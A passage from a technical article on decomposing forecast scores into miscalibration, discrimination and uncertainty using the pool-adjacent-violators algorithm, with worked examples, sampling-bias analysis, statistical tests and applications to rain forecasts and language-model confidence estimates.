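PAV had a similar role in speaker recognition, where a system judges whether two recordings come from the same person. Niko Brümmer and Johan du Preez introduced a logarithmic cost for such systems in 2006. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) describes how PAV splits this cost into a calibration cost and the cost that remains after recalibration. The calibration cost corresponds to MCB. The remaining cost, called "discrimination" in that field, corresponds to $\bar S_C$, or UNC minus DSC, so lower values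 are better.

The base rate is the more contested of the two choices. Siegert considers the long-run average a poor reference when outcomes have a trend or tend to persist, because a forecaster then gets credit for patterns that anyone could have used. In forecasts of European summer temperatures, Siegert replaced the long-run average with a forecast based on the previous year's temperature, and the resolution term fell from 0.079 to 0.043 kelvin. The reliability term did not change, because it does not depend on the reference forecast.

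### PAV on ten forecasts

PAV sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and puts each distinct value in its own group. If the event was more frequent in one group than in the next group up, the algorithm merges the two and recomputes the frequency for the combined group. If that frequency is now lower than the frequency in the group below, the algorithm merges those two as well. The algorithm stops when the frequencies never fall from one group to the next.

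In the ten-forecast example it works as follows:

1. The event with a forecast of 0.25 occurred and the one with 0.35 did not. Their frequencies, 1 and 0, are out of order, so they merge into a group with a frequency of 1/2.
2. The event at 0.45 did not occur either, so it joins them and the frequency falls to 1/3.
3. The event at 0.55 occurred and the one at 0.65 did not, so they merge into a group with a frequency of 1/2. This is above 1/3, so no further merging is necessary.
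4. The two lowest forecasts already have a frequency of 0 and the three highest a frequency of 1, so they stay as they are.

| Stated probability | Outcome | Recalibrated probability | Brier penalty as stated | Brier penalty after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.5625 | 0.4444 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.1225 | 0.1111 |
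| 0.45 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.2025 | 0.1111 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.2025 | 0.2500 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.4225 | 0.2500 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| **Mean** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0.1625** | **0.1167** |

The components are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{MCB}&=0.1625-0.1167=0.0458,\\
\text{DSC}&=0.2500-0.1167=0.1333,\\
\text{UNC}&=0.2500,
\end{aligned}$$

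and $0.0458-0.1333+0.2500=0.1625$. An order-preserving relabelling could therefore have removed at most 0.0458 from this forecaster's score. The order of merging does not matter, because the result also has a closed form. If the forecasts are distinct and in ascending order, the recalibrated value for forecast $t$ is

$$\hat p_t=\max_{i\le t}\;\min_{j\ge t}\;\frac{y_i+\dots+y_j}{j-i+1}.$$

For the forecast of 0.35, the best starting point is the forecast of 0.25. Among the runs that start there, the one ending at 0.45 has the lowest average outcome, 1/3.

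PAV assigns a probability of 1 to the top group based on only three outcomes, even if such events really have a 5% chance of not happening. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, explain that PAV serves here as a diagnostic of past forecasts, which is why evaluators fit it to the same data that they score. Anyone using the recalibrated values for new forecasts would have to test them on separate data. Even as a diagnostic, PAV fits some of the random variation in the outcomes, which inflates MCB and DSC in small samples.

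Plotting the recalibrated values against the stated probabilities also gives a reliability diagram. The curve has flat stretches, here at 1/3 between 0.25 and 0.45 and at 1/2 between 0.55 and 0.65. Each flat stretch is a bin whose edges PAV determines, and its height is the observed frequency in that bin.

MCB is larger here than the average squared distance between this curve and the diagonal, which is 0.0158, because PAV pooled different stated values. The remaining 0.0300 of MCB comes from forecasts that were in the wrong order within a merged group. The forecaster gave 0.25 to an event that occurred and 0.45 to one that did not. Recalibration gives both the same value, which removes the difference that worsened the score.

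### The same forecasts under the logarithmic score

The recalibrated probabilities are the same under the logarithmic score. Only the penalties change. The mean score is 0.478 for the stated forecasts, 0.330 for the recalibrated ones and 0.693 for a constant forecast of 0.5, so

$$0.478\approx\underbrace{0.148}_{\text{MCB}}-\underbrace{0.364}_{\text{DSC}}+\underbrace{0.693}_{\text{UNC}} .$$

These values are on a different scale from the Brier components, so an MCB of 0.148 here does not mean worse calibration than a Brier MCB of 0.0458.

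Suppose the forecaster had stated 1.00 instead of 0.95 for the last event, and the event had not occurred. Under the log score, the penalty for that forecast is infinite, which makes the mean score infinite too. The recalibrated score stays finite because PAV assigns a probability of 1 only to groups in which every event occurred. PAV now merges the top three forecasts into a group with a frequency of 2/3. DSC falls to 0.152 and UNC to 0.673, while MCB is infinite. Under the Brier score, the same mistake raises MCB only from 0.046 to 0.079.

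This happened to one of the agencies in the solar-flare comparison by Dimitriadis and colleagues. Under the Brier score, the Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had an MCB of 0.007, the second lowest of the four agencies and far below Trinity College Dublin's 0.034. Under the logarithmic score, their MCB was infinite, although their DSC was an ordinary 0.085. An infinite MCB can therefore mean that a forecaster was well calibrated except for a single forecast of 0 or 1 that turned out wrong. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend the Brier version of MCB as a calibration measure, mainly because of its link to Murphy's reliability term.

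### What the theorems guarantee

Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the isotonic decomposition has several properties that earlier versions lacked. It leaves no remainder for any set of forecasts, because its components are differences between mean scores. MCB and DSC are also never negative under any proper score.

PAV finds the best-scoring assignment of probabilities that never decreases as the stated probability rises. The original forecasts are one such assignment, so the recalibrated forecasts cannot score worse than them, and MCB cannot be negative. The constant base rate is another, so DSC cannot be negative either.

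MCB is zero if the forecasts are already calibrated, and DSC is zero if PAV merges everything into one group. Under a strictly proper score, these are the only cases in which they are zero. The share of wrong yes/no calls is not strictly proper, and under it the exaggerating forecaster has an MCB of zero, because changing 0.95 to 0.60 and 0.05 to 0.20 leaves every forecast on the same side of one half.

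The same recalibrated values are optimal under every proper score. To see why, suppose a user acts whenever the probability exceeds 0.4, and incurs a loss of 0.4 for each false alarm and 0.6 for each missed event. In the ten-forecast example, a user who relies on the original forecasts acts on the six from 0.45 upwards. This results in two false alarms and one missed event, for a total loss of 1.4. PAV puts only the top five above 0.4, which results in one false alarm and one missed event, for a total loss of 1.0. No other cutoff in the ranked list gives a lower loss.

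The same is true at every threshold. Proper scores are weighted averages of such costs over all thresholds. The Brier score weights the thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives more weight to those near 0 and 1. Values that are best at every threshold are therefore best under every proper score.

Brümmer and du Preez (2013) gave a general proof in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules*. The first publication of PAV, in 1955, had already proved the result for the logarithmic score, and later work covered the Brier score and other convex penalties. Brümmer and du Preez extended the result to non-convex penalties, such as one with a single threshold, which jumps when the forecast crosses that threshold.

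The isotonic recalibration is optimal only among recalibrations that preserve the order of the forecasts or merge them. Replacing each of the ten forecasts with its own outcome would reduce the score to zero, but this is the same useless result that came from Murphy's formula.

PAV uses only the order of the forecasts, so any strictly increasing transformation of them leaves DSC unchanged. For example, squaring all ten probabilities raises the Brier score from 0.163 to 0.188. DSC stays at 0.133, and the rise in MCB from 0.046 to 0.071 accounts for the whole increase.

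Under the Brier score, the isotonic and binned decompositions agree if the observed frequencies at the distinct forecast values never decrease as the forecast rises. PAV then leaves every frequency unchanged, so MCB equals REL and DSC equals RES. This holds for all three forecasters with 100 questions. If some frequencies are out of order, Prati and Johari show that MCB and DSC are never larger than REL and RES computed without bins. Both fall by the same amount because the total score and UNC stay the same. In the ten-forecast example, both fall by 0.1167, from a REL of 0.1625 to an MCB of 0.0458 and from a RES of 0.2500 to a DSC of 0.1333.

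### Rain in Niamey

Dimitriadis and colleagues applied the decomposition to four sets of one-day-ahead rain forecasts for Niamey. The journal version gives the number of forecasts as 92 and the preprint gives it as 86, but the components are identical in both. ENS is the raw output of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs 52 weather simulations and uses the share with rain as the probability. EMOS is a statistically corrected version of ENS. EPC is a reference forecast based on records of past weather (climatology), and Logistic is a purely statistical forecast.

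| Forecast | Brier score | MCB | DSC | UNC | Score after recalibration (UNC − DSC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 | 0.200 |
| EPC | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 | 0.212 |
| EMOS | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 | 0.214 |
| Logistic | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 | 0.188 |

UNC is the same in every row because all four methods forecast the same days. A forecast beats the constant base rate exactly when its DSC exceeds its MCB. ENS, from a leading weather centre, has a higher MCB than DSC, so its score of 0.266 is worse than the 0.244 for forecasting the base rate every day.

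ENS ranks the days well, with the second-highest DSC, but its probabilities are poorly calibrated, with an MCB three times that of any other method. The reliability diagram shows that when 9 to 20 of the 52 simulations (17% to 38%) had rain, it rained on only 12.5% of days. When 21 to 42 (40% to 81%) had rain, it rained on 48.1% of days. ENS mostly overstated the chance of rain in these two ranges.

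EMOS was meant to correct such errors, and it lowered MCB from 0.066 to 0.018. But DSC also fell, from 0.044 to 0.030, so the score improved by only 0.034 instead of 0.048. A strictly increasing transformation of the ENS probabilities would have left DSC unchanged, so EMOS must have changed the ranking of some days or given the same probability to days whose ENS probabilities differed. After recalibration, ENS would have scored 0.200 and EMOS 0.214. But with about 90 days of data, a difference of 0.014 may well be due to chance.

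Logistic has the best value in every column, but most of its lead over EMOS comes from discrimination. Their discrimination scores (DSC) differ by 0.026 and their miscalibration scores (MCB) by 0.001.

EPC beats the constant base rate too, even though it doesn't simulate the weather. This supports Siegert's complaint that the base rate can be too easy a reference. Nobody could have used the base rate as a forecast at the time, either, because it is only known once the season is over. In their evaluation of Australian thunderstorm forecasts, Loveday and colleagues kept the base rate for the decomposition but added a second benchmark, a climatological forecast that used the usual frequency of thunderstorms at each place and time of year. They plotted DSC against MCB, with diagonal lines joining points that have the same mean score, and drew an extra diagonal for the climatological forecast's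 score.

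## How far can the components be trusted in a finite sample?

Evaluators fit PAV to the same outcomes that they score, which makes both MCB and DSC too large on average. Even a perfectly calibrated model nearly always gets a positive MCB, because chance variation in the outcomes makes at least one of the adjustments PAV can make score slightly better than the original forecasts.

*Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that isotonic regression always has zero calibration error on the data used to fit it, even if its values would be poorly calibrated on new questions. This overfitting tends to be worst at the ends of the scale. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), on insurance prices, explains that if the policy with the lowest price also has the smallest claim, isotonic regression uses that claim alone as its estimate, with no averaging.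 It recommends merging the lowest bins with each other, and likewise the highest.

### The size of the bias

The bias is small for a calibrated forecaster who uses a few values many times. If PAV merges none of the values, each value $p$ adds $p(1-p)/n$ to the expected MCB under the Brier score. The informative forecaster, who states 0.60 for half the questions and 0.20 for the other half, therefore has an expected MCB of $(0.24+0.16)/n$, or 0.004 with 100 questions.

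If every forecast is different, PAV chooses its groups after seeing the outcomes, and the bias is larger. For calibrated forecasts drawn evenly at random between 0 and 1, the large-sample theory of isotonic regression, with a correction for small samples, gives approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{MCB}]\approx\frac{0.584}{n^{2/3}}-\frac{0.46}{n}.$$

The approximation is good even for tiny samples. With three forecasts it gives 0.127, while working through all eight patterns of outcomes gives 0.131.

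DSC has a similar problem. Suppose the forecasts are all different but have nothing to do with the outcomes, and every event has the same probability $q$. The true DSC is zero, but its expected value in the sample is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{DSC}]=\frac{q(1-q)}{n}\left(\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\right).$$

The table gives the expected components at four sample sizes. The last column uses $q=0.4$.

| Questions | Evenly spread, calibrated: MCB (true value 0) | Evenly spread, calibrated: DSC (true value 0.083) | Informative forecaster: MCB (true value 0) | Random forecasts: DSC (true value 0) |
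|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.103 | 0.0040 | 0.010 |
| 300 | 0.012 | 0.094 | 0.0013 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.0054 | 0.088 | 0.0004 | 0.0016 |
| 10,000 | 0.0012 | 0.085 | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |

An MCB of 0.012 on 300 questions corresponds to a root-mean-square gap of 0.11, which anyone who expected a calibrated model to score zero would take for serious miscalibration. In the Niamey example, which has about 90 days of data, three of the four rain forecasts had an MCB between 0.017 and 0.022. These values are not evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated forecaster with evenly spread probabilities would average about 0.024 on that many days. The raw weather simulations had an MCB of 0.066, well above that average.

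The bias depends on how many groups PAV forms. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) proves that with $n$ yes/no outcomes, the number of groups cannot exceed about $0.88\,n^{2/3}$. Eighteen outcomes, for example, can produce at most seven different recalibrated values: 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1. With 1,000 distinct forecasts, the limit is about 90 groups, whereas Murphy's formula would use 1,000. The paper also reviews earlier results, in which the number of groups grows only like $\log n$ when the forecasts are unrelated to the outcomes, and like $n^{1/3}$ in a standard model with Gaussian noise.

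Overfitting lowers the recalibrated score, which inflates MCB and DSC by the same amount, so the inflation cancels in the difference DSC − MCB. Gneiting and Resin divide this difference by UNC to get a coefficient $R^*$, the fraction by which the forecaster's score is lower than the base-rate forecast's. An evaluator can therefore trust a finding that a model beats the base rate even when both components are inflated, apart from the ordinary sampling error in the mean score.

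### Consistency bands and confidence bands

A *consistency band* shows how far the PAV curve would stray from the diagonal by chance if the forecasts were calibrated. Dimitriadis and colleagues compute it by repeatedly drawing new outcomes from the stated probabilities and refitting PAV. An evaluator can also record MCB in each simulated dataset. If the observed MCB exceeds nearly all the simulated values, chance is unlikely to explain it.

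A *confidence band* is drawn around the estimated curve instead of the diagonal and shows which true curves are compatible with the data. To compute it, Dimitriadis and colleagues draw the new outcomes from PAV's recalibrated probabilities. In their simulations, the average coverage of 90% bands of both kinds across the forecast values was about 90% or slightly higher.

The confidence bands have less theoretical support. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, point out that resampling is inconsistent for isotonic regression, so such a band may not reach its stated coverage even with more data. This matters less for consistency bands, which are built by drawing outcomes from the stated probabilities, which are known exactly, rather than from an estimated curve.

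The same paper constructs a confidence band without resampling. For every run of neighbouring forecasts, it computes exact binomial bounds from the number of events in the run. Since the true curve never falls, the upper bound holds for the lowest forecast in the run and everything below it, and the lower bound holds for the highest forecast and everything above it. After correcting for the number of runs, the method uses the tightest bounds at each point as the band. The whole curve lies inside the band with the stated confidence at any sample size, assuming only that the outcomes are independent and the curve does not decrease.

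These bands need at least 5,000 observations to be usefully narrow, and few forecasting benchmarks for language models are that large. With enough data, however, the band can support the conclusion that a model is close to calibrated, which an ordinary test of perfect calibration cannot do. In the paper's example, a model predicts low birth weight in a large dataset. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares binned forecasts with observed frequencies, clearly rejected calibration, but the band contained the diagonal everywhere and was narrow at the small probabilities that matter most in this application. The test had presumably detected a deviation too small to be practically important.

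The width of all these bands also depends on how many different values the forecaster uses. With only a few values, each collects more outcomes as the dataset grows, and the error of the PAV curve shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data. For continuous forecasts, PAV has to pool different forecasts to average out the noise, and wider groups blur the curve. The error then shrinks only with the cube root, and halving it takes eight times as much data. Binning can match the cube-root rate if the number of bins grows suitably with the sample, but with a fixed number of bins the estimate generally doesn't converge to the true curve. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, PAV had a lower mean squared error than every binning method they tried, at all sample sizes.

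### Recalibrating on separate data

An evaluator can avoid the upward bias by fitting PAV on separate data, as Berta and colleagues do for calibration error. *Cross-fitting* does this without setting any data aside. The evaluator divides the questions into, say, ten parts and recalibrates each part with a map fitted to the other nine, so that no forecast's own outcome influences its recalibrated value.

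When the PAV map is fitted to one set of questions and scored on another, the three components still add up to the mean score, but MCB and DSC can be negative. MCB is negative if the recalibrated forecasts score worse than the original ones, and DSC is negative if they score worse than the base rate. Under the logarithmic score, the recalibrated forecasts can score infinitely badly, because PAV often assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to the groups at the ends, and a single new question with the opposite outcome makes the score infinite. The components also depend on how the evaluator splits the data, which is the kind of arbitrary choice PAV was supposed to remove.

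Cross-fitting doesn't remove the bias entirely, either. The fitted map contains noise, so it improves the forecasts less than the ideal map would, and MCB comes out too low. For the calibrated forecaster with evenly spread probabilities, the expected MCB is about $-0.195/m^{2/3}$, where $m$ is the number of questions used to fit the map. With 1,000 questions and ten parts, that is −0.002, compared with +0.005 when PAV is fitted and evaluated on the same data. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) derives finite-sample bounds on prediction error for this case, where the original forecast already equals the true conditional mean and recalibration can only add noise.

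Calculating MCB both on the fitted data and with cross-fitting takes little compute. If MCB is clearly positive even with cross-fitting, the model has miscalibration that a simple map can repair on new questions. A calibrated model would typically have an MCB that is positive on the fitted data and slightly negative with cross-fitting.

Rossellini and colleagues prove that, if PAV is fitted on $n$ fresh cases, the expected calibration error of the recalibrated forecasts on new cases shrinks at a rate of at least $n^{-1/6}$, up to a logarithmic factor. They assume only that the cases are independent draws from the same distribution and that the outcomes are binary. No such guarantee is possible for recalibration methods that keep all distinct forecasts distinct, such as Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve. But the rate for PAV is very slow, since halving the bound takes 64 times as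 much data, ignoring the logarithmic factor.

### Testing whether two models differ

Bands describe one forecaster at a time. To find out whether two models differ in calibration or in discrimination, an evaluator needs a test for the difference between their components. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, provide one, but they replace PAV with a straight line. The recalibrated forecast is

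$$\hat p_i=a+b\,p_i,$$

where $a$ and $b$ minimise the mean score. Economists have used this regression since 1969, when Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed testing whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, as they should be for a calibrated forecast. MCB now measures how much the best line improves the score.

Dimitriadis and Puke avoid isotonic regression because it overfits, especially when the forecasts are close to calibrated, and because the large-sample behaviour of its components remains unclear, particularly for time series. They fit a line instead, which has only two parameters. MCB and DSC still can't be negative, because a line can reproduce both the original forecasts ($a=0$, $b=1$) and a constant ($b=0$). A logistic curve doesn't guarantee this because it can't leave the forecasts unchanged.

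The test has to deal with a complication at zero. If the true components are positive, the estimated difference between two forecasters is approximately normal in large samples. If a forecaster's true MCB is zero, the estimate can only err upwards, and the normal approximation fails. Since the evaluator doesn't know which case applies, Dimitriadis and Puke compute a p-value $p^+$ for the first case and p-values $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the hypotheses that each forecaster's MCB is zero. They then report

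$$p=\min\bigl(1,\ \max\bigl(p^+,\ 2\min(p_1,p_2)\bigr)\bigr).$$

The test for DSC works the same way, so both tests are conservative. In simulations of mean forecasts with 500 observations, they rejected a true hypothesis at most the intended 10% of the time. When two forecasters differed in only one component, the test for that component still detected the difference more often than the standard Diebold–Mariano test, which compares the overall scores. The overall score includes noise from both components, which can hide a difference in one.

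For example, Dimitriadis and Puke compared two surveys of expected US inflation, the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the University of Michigan's survey of consumers, over 154 quarters from 1982 to 2020. The professionals had a lower mean squared error, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.284), and neither was the difference in miscalibration. The difference in discrimination was significant (p = 0.037), and the test could not reject the hypothesis that the consumers' forecasts had no discrimination. It makes sense that professionals know more about where inflation is heading, but 0.037 is the smallest of three p-values from the same comparison, so the evidence is moderate.

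A forecaster with a significant MCB can still have a better overall score than one without. In the same paper, a model of stock-market volatility that uses prices from within the trading day failed the Mincer–Zarnowitz test ($p=0.001$), while a model that uses only daily returns passed it ($p=0.991$). But the first model had a much better score (1.775 against 2.522), because its DSC was higher (6.732 against 5.951) and its MCB was only 0.034.

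The line's weakness is that it can't correct a curved pattern, such as forecasts that are accurate in the middle but too extreme at both ends. For the exaggerating forecaster this doesn't matter, because a line can move two values anywhere, and linear recalibration gives the same MCB of 0.0725 as PAV. In the ten-forecast example the results are very different:

| Recalibration | MCB | DSC | UNC | Brier score |
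|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAV | 0.0458 | 0.1333 | 0.2500 | 0.1625 |
| Line | 0.0001 | 0.0876 | 0.2500 | 0.1625 |

The best line has an intercept of −0.015 and a slope of 1.03, so it leaves the forecasts almost unchanged. PAV changes them much more, but with only ten forecasts even a calibrated forecaster would have an average MCB of about 0.08, so most or all of that correction may be noise. The line is the safer choice for a test with a few hundred questions. With thousands of questions, PAV can show bends in the calibration curve that a line can't fit.

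### Confidence in round numbers

Language models state coarse percentages, which also affects the components. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to judge the sentiment of movie reviews and state its confidence. The model used only eight different values on the whole dataset and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Across four classification datasets, the five most common values accounted for 45 to 93% of all stated confidences, depending on how the evaluator elicited them.

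Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, found the same in 25 combinations of nine models and three yes/no benchmarks. They counted the different confidence levels at which an operator could set a threshold for accepting a model's answer. Stated confidence usually ranked the cases well but had only 1 to 13 such levels. GPT-5-nano had a single level on each of the three benchmarks. Recalibration can merge levels but can't add any, because it maps each stated confidence to a single new value.

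Ties between forecasts make the isotonic decomposition more stable. A model that uses only eight confidence values has at most eight groups, and its calibration curve converges at the faster square-root rate. Rarely used values are still a problem, because four answers at 60% confidence give only a rough estimate of how often such answers are right.

The difference in bias matters when an evaluator compares a model that uses only a few distinct probabilities with one that uses many. With 300 questions, the expected MCB is 0.0013 for the calibrated forecaster with two values and 0.012 for the calibrated forecaster with evenly spread values. If both were language models, the second would seem worse calibrated only because it uses more distinct probabilities, and its DSC would be inflated too.

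For the same reason, evaluators should not break ties with random noise. The base-rate forecaster, which always forecasts 0.40, has a DSC of exactly zero. Adding a tiny random amount to each of its 100 forecasts makes them all different, and PAV then gives an average DSC of 0.010 from noise alone.

Ties have distorted another common measure, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which tracks accuracy as the model declines to answer its least confident cases. Many researchers join the points of this curve with straight lines, which credits a method with thresholds that its coarse scores do not allow. When Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five confidence methods, agreement among four samples ranked first with straight lines (0.808) and last with steps (0.683). The isotonic decomposition needs no interpolation because it scores only the forecasts that the model made.

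Evaluators can get finer values from a model. Merdjanovska and colleagues weighted each digit of the stated percentage by the probability that the model gave it, which raised the number of distinct values per dataset from at most 12 to between 630 and 2,227. The ranking hardly improved, with the average area under the ROC curve rising from 0.661 to 0.670. Sun and colleagues asked ten sub-questions about each case and combined the answers, which gave between 105 and 282 levels for every model except GPT-5-nano but often made the ranking worse. For GPT-4.1-mini on biomedical questions, the area under the precision–recall curve fell from 0.953 to 0.667, close to what random guessing would achieve. A jump in DSC after a change like this is worth checking with cross-fitting, because hundreds of new values give PAV many more chances to fit noise.

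### Questions that share an outcome

Dimitriadis and colleagues caution that the bands for the PAV curve assume independent, or at least exchangeable, outcomes. The outcomes of forecasting questions often violate this assumption. A benchmark may include questions on whether a bill will pass by March, by June and by December, or on ten companies whose share prices all fall in the same crash.

The informative forecaster's 100 questions might cover only 20 events, with each event asked about in five wordings that get the same forecast and have the same outcome. There would then be only 20 independent outcomes, so the expected MCB would be about $0.40/20=0.02$ instead of 0.004. A consistency band that treated the questions as independent would be far too narrow, and a calibrated model could easily fall outside it.

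If questions come in groups of $m$ and the forecast errors within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent questions. With 300 questions in groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the evaluator has about as much information as 100 independent questions would provide. Dependence can also reduce variance. For example, if there is one question per cardinal about who will become pope in a conclave, exactly one cardinal is chosen, so the total number of events is fixed, whereas it would vary if the questions were independent.

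Different kinds of dependence need different remedies. Dimitriadis and Puke use standard errors that allow for correlation over time, which suits quarterly inflation forecasts. For questions grouped by event or topic, an evaluator can resample whole groups instead of single questions, and should keep each group in one fold when cross-fitting. Otherwise PAV is fitted to the outcome of one wording of a question and then used to recalibrate the forecast for another, so the fitting and evaluation data are no longer separate. Consistency bands are harder to correct because simulating new outcomes requires knowing how likely related events are to occur together. A model that gives one probability per question doesn't provide that.

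## What can good component values conceal?

An evaluator computes the components from the stated probabilities and outcomes alone, without using the content of the questions. A forecaster with an MCB of zero can therefore be far off on every question, even when unlimited data removes sampling error.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to every question in a set. Half the questions are about politics, and 90% of those events occur. The other half are about sport, and 50% of those events occur. Overall 70% occur, so the model is calibrated. MCB and DSC are both zero, so the Brier score equals UNC, which is 0.21. But the model's forecasts are 20 percentage points too low on politics and 20 points too high on sport. A forecaster who stated 0.9 for politics and 0.5 for sport would score 0.17.

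A model that states 0.7 for events that all have a 70% chance gets the same components, although nobody could improve on its forecasts. A reader can't distinguish the two cases from the components alone.

The difference of 0.04 is the *information loss*. Researchers usually call it *grouping loss*, because it comes from grouping cases with different probabilities under one forecast. Let $\pi$ be the probability of the event given the stated forecast $p$, and let $q$ be its probability given everything in the question. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive this extended decomposition for any proper score:

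$$\mathbb{E}[S(p,Y)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(p,\pi)]}_{\text{miscalibration}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(\pi,q)]}_{\text{information loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[e(q)]}_{\text{irreducible uncertainty}} .$$

As in Bröcker's formula, $d$ is the extra penalty for a wrong probability and $e$ is the expected penalty for a correct one. For the politics and sport questions, the split is $0.21=0+0.04+0.17$.

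If event frequencies never fall as the forecast rises, the last two terms add up to UNC − DSC, the score after recalibration. Under the Brier score, information loss is the average variance of $q$ among cases with the same forecast. Adding it to DSC gives the total variance of $q$, so information loss is how far the forecaster's discrimination fell short of the maximum possible on these questions.

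Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a more extreme example, in which half the events have a probability of 0.9, the other half 0.1, and the forecaster always states 0.5. Information loss accounts for 0.16 of the total Brier score of 0.25, and for 0.368 of the total logarithmic score of 0.693.

Recalibration cannot reduce information loss, because it gives all questions with the same stated probability, such as 0.7, the same new value. Reducing that loss requires using the content of the questions, for example by training the model further or by correcting its politics and sport forecasts separately.

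The size of the loss also depends on what counts as available information. If $q$ were based on the day's news as well as the question, part of the irreducible uncertainty would become information loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado allow for this with a fourth term for facts about the world that can't be learned from the question.

Nobody observes $q$, so information loss is much harder to estimate than miscalibration. *Beyond calibration* (2022) estimates only a lower bound. It divides cases with similar forecasts into groups and measures how much the event frequencies differ between them. This misses any differences that remain within a group. The paper found that image and text classifiers could be calibrated and still have very uneven errors. For the image classifier ConvNeXt, the information loss was larger than the miscalibration.

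An evaluator who already suspects a particular division can compute the components separately for each group:

| Questions | MCB | DSC | UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.04 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Sport | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The missing 0.04 now appears as miscalibration within each group. *Multicalibration* requires a forecaster to be calibrated in every group of a specified collection. But smaller groups have more sampling error, so an evaluator can't check every conceivable group.

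### Hidden miscalibration in language models

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B when each of about 5,000 people was born. They measured its confidence by the agreement between repeated answers. The overall reliability curve was close to the diagonal, as were the curves for American and French people, but confidence was very poorly calibrated for Indian and Chinese people.

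Their estimate of the information loss on these questions is nevertheless only 0.002, out of a Brier score of 0.114. (Some of the paper's Brier scores exceed 1, so it must be using Brier's original scale, which doubles today's values.) The estimate is only a lower bound, and a low average can also hide a serious failure for a small group. If accuracy for 1% of the people were 30 percentage points below that for others with the same confidence, this would add only about 0.002 to the loss on the same scale.

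Evaluators often don't know which groups to check. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) search for them automatically in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*. Their method arranges the questions in a space where those with similar calibration errors lie close together, then averages the error $y-p$ over each question's neighbours. The model is overconfident on questions of that kind if the average is negative and underconfident if it is positive. A penalty makes the method less likely to isolate single questions, which would fit noise.

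They applied this method to twelve language models on each of four benchmarks. The models came from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families and had not been trained as chatbots. Three benchmarks contain exam questions, while the fourth, HH-RLHF, asks which of two chatbot responses a person preferred. On HH-RLHF, Qwen3-8B seemed only moderately miscalibrated overall, but they found one region where it was strongly overconfident and another where it was strongly underconfident. The benchmark's own labels, "helpful" and "harmless", did not fully reveal this pattern.

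In 18 of the 48 combinations, SmoothECE was at least 0.06 higher in the worse of the two regions than on the whole test set. In these 18, the worse region contained 41% of the test questions on average. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar identified the regions using training questions and measured the errors on separate test questions, so the gap does not come from selecting regions by their test results. Some of the other combinations showed mostly uniform overconfidence, which an ordinary MCB would reveal.

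A region could also look worse just because it has many questions at confidence levels where the model is worst calibrated. A reliability diagram would show this, and isotonic regression would correct it. In the study, isotonic regression improved calibration overall, but its effect within the regions was less consistent, and it often worsened calibration on questions where the model had been well calibrated. Correcting each question by the average error of its neighbours reduced the error in both regions. This is good evidence that the stated confidence did not reflect some of the information in the questions.

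In several model families, the unevenness increased with model size. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that larger models may improve faster in some subjects than in others. If so, a low overall MCB could become less informative as models grow, although the study covers only answers that are either right or wrong.

### When higher forecasts mean lower frequencies

The isotonic decomposition assumes that events never become less frequent as the forecast probability rises, but forecasts can be in the wrong order. Suppose a forecaster states 0.2 for half the questions and 0.8 for the other half, but the events occur 80% of the time after a forecast of 0.2 and 20% of the time after a forecast of 0.8. The pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm, which the isotonic decomposition uses to recalibrate forecasts, merges the two groups and assigns 0.5 to every question. The binned decomposition keeps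 the groups separate, with event frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Decomposition | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic | MCB = 0.27 | DSC = 0 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Binned | REL = 0.36 | RES = 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

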